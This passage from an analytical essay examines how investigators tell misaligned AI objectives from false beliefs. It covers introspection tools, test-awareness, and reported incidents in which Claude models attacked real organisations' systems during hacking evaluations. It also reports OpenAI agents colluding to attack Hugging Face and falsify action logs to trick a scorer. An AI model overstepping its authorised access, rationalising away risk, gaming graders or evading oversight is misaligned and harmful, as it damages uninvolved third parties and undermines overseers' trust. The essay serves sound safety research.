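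This is a problem for claims about what a model believed. A tool might find a signal suggesting that a model considered a shortcut legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have refused to take the shortcut had it thought the shortcut was illegitimate, and the signal alone doesn't establish this. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours in their data were simple, and that the tools may work better on sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader.

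They also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training included no data about hints. They may have made these predictions by reading the transcript as an outsider would, rather than through introspection. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results.

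The number of runs limits what any such experiment can detect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used CHIVE on a newer Qwen model with only ten responses per prompt. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the measured difference between two sets of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points even when the edit has no effect. With 30 runs per set, it is still about 13 points. Some of the training data came from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 10. Leaving out the cases in between reduces errors, but an edit that appears to do nothing may still have a moderate effect.

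### Deception and confusion in information theory

Another proposed test compares how an agent behaves with and without an observer. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates it with two AI gardeners whose owners want natural gardens full of native plants. Alpha has come to value symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and proudly explains why. Beta understands what its owner wants but prefers plain grass, which is easier to maintain. It plants native flowers before each time its owner visits and replaces them with grass afterwards.

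Young calls Alpha confused and Beta deceptive. "Confusion" here means that the agent's goal has drifted from the intended one, not that it has a false belief about its surroundings. Both agents therefore have misaligned objectives, but only Beta hides its objective.

To define the difference, let $G$ be the intended goal, $A$ the agent's actual goal, $B$ its behaviour and $O$ whether someone is observing it (1 if so, 0 if not). The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ measures how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and the *entropy* $H(G)$ measures the initial uncertainty about the intended goal. An agent is confused in Young's sense if its actual goal reveals little about the intended one:

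$$I(G;A) \ll H(G)$$

It is deceptive if its behaviour reveals much less about its goal when someone is observing:

$$I(A;B \mid O=1) \ll I(A;B \mid O=0)$$

Suppose half of a large group of shop agents want profit and half want a tidy warehouse. If all of them place good orders while the owner watches, their behaviour carries 0 bits of information about their goals. If only the profit-seekers place good orders when the owner is away, an agent's behaviour carries 1 bit, enough to identify its goal.

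The example has to use a group of agents because the measures depend on uncertainty about the goal. For a single agent with a fixed goal, both quantities in the second formula are zero, whether or not it is deceptive. To apply the formula to one agent, an investigator would have to define a range of goals that the agent might have had. The investigator can still use the idea behind the formula by checking whether the agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

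The distinction also doesn't cover the agent with the wrong sales file. It has the intended goal and behaves the same whether or not the owner watches, so it is neither confused nor deceptive in Young's sense, but it still declines good orders. An agent may also change its behaviour under observation for innocent reasons, for example because it asks permission whenever somebody is there to give it.

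### Models that suspect a test

An agent's behaviour is influenced by whether it thinks it is being watched, which an experimenter can control only partly. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it thinks nothing is at stake. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which misbehaviour a scenario was testing for and then deliberately chose it.

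Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that also works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. In the experiments with the funding email, Kimi K2.5 voiced suspicion in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved nearly the same in those runs as in the others. The researchers took this as a sign that it was not adjusting its behaviour to the test. But a reader of their post pointed out that the model might suspect a test in nearly every run and mention it only in some. Both groups would then consist mostly of runs in which the model suspected a test, and comparing them would reveal little about how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

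One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 could not reliably distinguish simulated tasks based on real use from actual use. But when prompted, they could still identify the alignment tests, apparently from the tasks themselves. No model sabotaged the research it was given, which is reassuring only to the extent that the models did not hold back because they had recognised a test.

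The problem is greater with some newer models. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the incident involving Mythos 5, they left out GPT-6 Astra because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, but thought this might be partly because it more often considered that it might be in an alignment test. To find out whether its objectives had also improved, they would need a scenario that it believed was real.

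## Acting on a doubtful belief when the stakes are high

An agent that suspects it is being tested has to decide how to handle the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the shop's owner tells his agent that it is working on a practice copy of the customer records and asks it to practise clearing them out. The agent notices some orders from this morning, decides that the copy must be very realistic, and deletes everything, but the records are real. Deleting them was the right choice given what the agent believed, and the owner had told it that nothing was at stake. Whether this excuses the agent depends on how well its belief fitted the evidence and how sure it needed to be before acting.

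### Reasonable and unreasonable false beliefs

If nothing had distinguished the live records from a copy, the agent's belief would have been reasonable and the owner would be to blame. The case is less clear because this morning's orders gave the agent a reason to doubt its belief, and it did nothing about it. Its choice was still subjectively rational, because it fitted the belief.

The mathematician W. K. Clifford described a similar fault in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts its condition, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has returned safely from many voyages, and by the time it sails he sincerely believes it is sound. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the man was guilty despite his sincerity, because he had no right to the belief on the evidence he had,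 and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

The shipowner's belief is convenient because it lets him do what he already wanted. Convenient beliefs can be true and well supported, so an investigator has to find out whether the convenience influenced the belief. One way is to change what the believer stands to gain. If the shipowner would have judged the same ship unsafe when somebody else was paying for the overhaul, the evidence did not determine his belief.

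An agent can also keep a false belief by dismissing clues one at a time. Suppose the shop's agent starts with a credence of 1% that the records are live. It finds ten independent clues, each twice as likely if the records are live as if they are a copy. Each clue doubles the odds, so ten clues raise them from 1 to 99 to 1,024 to 99, a credence of about 91%. But if the agent dismisses each clue because it raises the credence only from 1% to about 2%, and goes back to 1% before considering the next, it will never change its mind.

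The agent might instead explain all the clues at once by supposing that the copy is perfect. A perfect copy would contain the same clues as the live records, so no clue can count against it. But most copies are imperfect, and the agent should have accounted for this from the start. If one copy in 500 is perfect, its initial credence in a perfect copy should be about 0.99/500 ≈ 0.002, compared with 0.01 for live records. Once the clues have ruled out ordinary copies, its credence that the records are live should be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.002), or about 83%. This agent has considered the truth but mishandled the evidence for it, whereas an agent with a misspecified model can reason correctly and still hold a false belief.

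### How sure an agent has to be

Let $r$ be an agent's credence that its target is real. Acting gains $G$ if the target is a simulation and does harm $H$ if it is real, while holding back gains and loses nothing. Acting is then worth

$$(1-r)G - rH,$$

which is positive only if

$$r < \frac{G}{G+H}.$$

If the harm is 99 times the gain, the threshold is a 1% chance of harm. An agent that is 95% sure that nothing is at stake should not act, because the expected value of acting is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, in units of the gain.

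An observer can also use the formula to infer how much an agent cares about the harm. If an agent acts at a credence of 10% and plans well, it must weigh the harm at less than 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the gain. If it weighs the harm at 99 times the gain and acts at the same credence, it has planned badly.

An observer has to know an agent's credence to infer from its choice how it weighs the harm. An agent with a 0.5% credence that the target is real, which weighs the harm at 99 times the gain, will act. So will an agent with a 10% credence that weighs the harm at 5 times the gain. Stronger evidence that the target is real can help the observer tell them apart. If both credences rise to 12%, the first agent stops because its threshold is 1%, but the second carries on because its threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

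An agent can often check before acting, and it may be wrong to skip the check even when acting without one beats doing nothing. If a check settles the question but lowers the payoff by $c$, checking first is worth $(1-r)G - c$, which is better than acting without checking whenever $rH$ is greater than $c$. Suppose the gain is 1, the harm is 50 and the credence is 1%. The credence is below the threshold of about 2%, so acting without checking beats doing nothing and is worth 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. Checking first, with $c = 0.1$, raises this to 0.89.

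### Three models that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how three Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of hacking skill. The models had to find a secret text on another machine. The prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

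Each model therefore began with a false belief that it had good reason to hold. As Anthropic pointed out, such tests often include realistic details, so these details are not clear evidence that a target is real. The models differed in how they responded as signs accumulated that the target was real.

| Model | Signs that the target was real | What the model concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
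| Claude Opus 4.7 | A working website with real users | The company was real but part of the exercise | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Genuine security certificates, and unknown systems installing its software | The simulation was very elaborate | Carried on |
| An internal research model | The name of a real company | The internet was a replica, and later that the company was real | Stopped |

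Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this reading, the models did what the test required while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that reading, since a badly configured test worries customers and investors less than a model that disregards harm. Nolan reported in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026) that the company was preparing for a stock market listing at an expected value of more than $1 trillion. That doesn't make the reading false, but it is a reason to look closely at the evidence, which consisted largely of what the models had written about their own beliefs.

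In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It had since rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence, questioned the models partway through and examined their internal signals. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. This conclusion is more credible because it is unwelcome to the company, although in the same assessment Anthropic also reported, more favorably to itself, that newer models generally behave better and that the faults were not of a new kind.

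### How Mythos 5 kept believing in a simulation

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. It had written beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026. That date was correct. Models run after their training data ends, so a date later than they expect is normal on a real machine and is poor evidence of a simulation.

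To test whether the model could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of it the results of each action in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of actions. Part of this gap may be justified, because the original had been told earlier that it was in a simulation and the copies had not. That was a good reason to start with a low credence that the internet was real, but not to treat almost every new clue as part of the simulation.

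The model's answers also changed after it decided to publish the package. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The rate later fell to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published. By then the model had seen more signs of a real internet, so it should have become less confident that it was in a simulation, but it seems to have become more confident as it went ahead, like Clifford's shipowner.

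In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The question gave it a reason to prefer a lower number but no new evidence. At 5%, continuing is rational only if the harm if the target is real is less than 19 times the gain if it isn't. At 1%, the harm can be up to 99 times the gain, so the revision made the same choice easier to defend.

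In the model's favour, its next step was only to register an account, which would do little harm by itself, and it said it would stop if it met what looked like genuine identity checks. But it later published the package without ever systematically testing whether the internet was real, and all it could gain was the answer to an exercise. If attacking strangers' systems is 1,000 times as bad as solving the exercise is good, even a 1% credence that the internet is real is ten times too high to justify publishing.

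Exchanges like this were common. In 56% of cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model went back to saying it was certain that nothing was real. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

### Whether better evidence would have stopped it

Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said its target might be real in about 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. Järviniemi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reran a different incident involving Mythos 5.

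An agent that gives the harm little weight would behave like this, because even a large rise in its credence that the target is real would leave it below the threshold for changing its behavior. Alternatively, what the model wrote about the internet may have had little to do with what guided its actions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since a model that writes that its target "might be real" could have a credence of 2% or 60%.

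When the results included an explicit statement that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model therefore gave the harm some weight. But if it was planning well and would stop only when its credence that the machine was real was above 90%, it would have to weigh the harm at about a ninth of the gain.

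Planning failures also seem to have contributed. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before choosing its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. It had the same information about its permission in both cases, so a false belief or a misaligned objective doesn't easily explain the difference. Its own recent actions seem to have led it to continue.

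Mythos 5's behaviour fits recklessness better than a knowing violation, because the model acknowledged a risk to real systems, set it aside and went ahead. A knowing violation would require it to have recognised that its developer would not want the act, and these results do not establish that it did. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment a simulation in its reasoning, a tool that translates internal signals into text indicated that it represented the environment as real. But such tools can produce false details, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

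### Opus 4.7's belief about permission

Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it was attacking a real company, but it wrongly thought the company was part of the exercise. It thought so because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it from the test machine.

When Anthropic asked the model at various points what the system was, it gave these average probabilities: 47% that it was a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it was an unrelated real company. With a 25% chance that the company was unrelated, attacking it is rational only if the harm is less than three times the gain. The probabilities the model gave when questioned may not match those it acted on, but if they do, it took a one-in-four chance of harming an uninvolved company.

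Reruns supported the view that the model's belief about permission affected its behavior. The model engaged with the company's system in about 69% of unaltered reruns. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), as expected, because the model already thought the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. A direct message from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

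Opus 4.7 would therefore respect a refusal but did not look for one. It questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission and whether this covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it did not have permission. Its attack was consistent with its belief, but it gave up that belief when asked questions it could easily have asked itself.

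### The model that stopped

The internal research model behaved best in the original incident. After its assigned target went offline, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It then broke into other organisations' systems, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In July, Anthropic called this a hopeful sign but warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

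The reruns were less encouraging. They started from the point where the model had recognised the company, and it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If it had instead settled on continuing in most reruns, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

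The model's tests were also less impartial than they looked. A separate copy of the model classified 66% of the evidence from this period as pointing to the real internet, while the model had interpreted only 31% of it that way in its own reasoning. When questioned afterwards, the model always acknowledged at least some bias.

Anthropic then changed the model's incentives by telling it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun with this option, the model abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was offline. It had been attacking other systems partly because it had no acceptable way to give up. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work.

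### Operational failure or misalignment

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than as four separate model failures, because the same outside company built all four tests. The misconfiguration was necessary for the incidents, since none of the models could have harmed a real organisation from an isolated test environment.

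But the misconfiguration cannot explain why models that received the same information behaved differently. Anthropic placed nine models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and recorded what each did next. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always did. So a model could read everything Mythos 5 had read and make a better choice. The comparison covers a single turn, after a history that another model had produced. It doesn't rank the models in general, since Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal model had started to attack other systems.

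Correcting either cause would probably have prevented much of the harm. The same was true of the shop agent that declined an order because it was both somewhat pessimistic and somewhat cautious. Anthropic's July reading was right about the misconfiguration, and the later investigation also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. But the July reading was wrong to treat the models as having played no part in their false beliefs, because their own reasoning had helped sustain those beliefs.

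The problem is less common in the newer models, but it persists. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. That belief was correct, so Anthropic cannot tell from these runs how often the models would mistake a real system for a simulation.

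### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that depended on a false belief about how a test would be scored. The test was ExploitGym, in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret text called the flag. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

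The agents could already derive the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Attacking a company therefore looks pointless if the motive was the seemingly obvious one, stealing the answers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, identifies the missing belief. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to read a record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

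Suppose an agent cares only about passing and is 90% sure that the scorer checks how it got the flag. If it submits a derived flag, it has a 10% chance of passing. If the attack has a 20% chance of revealing a way past the check, attacking first raises the agent's chance of passing to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. An agent that knew there was no check would submit the flag immediately and pass for certain.

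The false belief was fairly reasonable, since the instructions also said an agent would fail if it used any other approach. It fitted the evidence better than Mythos 5's belief in a simulated internet. But it is a weaker excuse, because it concerned what would earn a pass and gave the agents no reason to think the attack was harmless. The calculation above favours the attack only because it leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

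The same belief explains why some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Agents that had already seen a derived flag thought the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next. Other agents urged them to end their runs early in experiments that would reveal something about the scorer. One that agreed wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If its flag was correct, the agent could have submitted it and passed, so it gave up far more than it thought.

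An agent with little to lose by helping the others still needs a reason to help them, and METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Some still weighed the risks, and one abandoned an experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps more than a 20% chance of harming its own result.

To compare motives, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each of the 100 could be given more than one motive.

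| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The second figure shows that the agents were still interested in solutions. This fits their belief about the scorer, since a solution that used the specified flaw would have passed the check they expected. But according to the benchmark's own estimate, 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the specified way, and many of the agents were already confident that their program was one of these.

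### What the agents knew about crossing boundaries

According to METR, the agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for several hours took part. If METR is right about what they realised, they knowingly did wrong. Telling the agents that the scorer checked only the flag would have removed their main reason for this attack, but they would still have been willing to break into a company's systems to pass a test.

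Some of the agents may have thought they had approval. They received requests and assignments from one another, which they may have taken for instructions. A researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why an agent followed a plan it would not have started, but it is a less plausible explanation for the agents that organised the attack.

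The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, they reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. This fits the rest of the account, but people might have relied on the same records, and the investigators' own data contained some falsified entries.

The evidence about motives has serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to delegate most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so METR warns that their accounts may be too charitable. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. The investigation covered only dates OpenAI had defined and seven questions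 the two sides had agreed on. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that the report discloses any redactions important to its conclusions.

The investigators also could not run the most useful counterfactual test, telling the agents truthfully that the scorer checked only the flag and seeing whether they still attacked, because they had no access to the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Their account of the motives therefore rests heavily on the agents' chains of thought, which may leave out what drove the attack. But the agents' behaviour supports the central claim about their beliefs. They held flags that would have passed, and spent days trying to make them look legitimate instead of submitting them.
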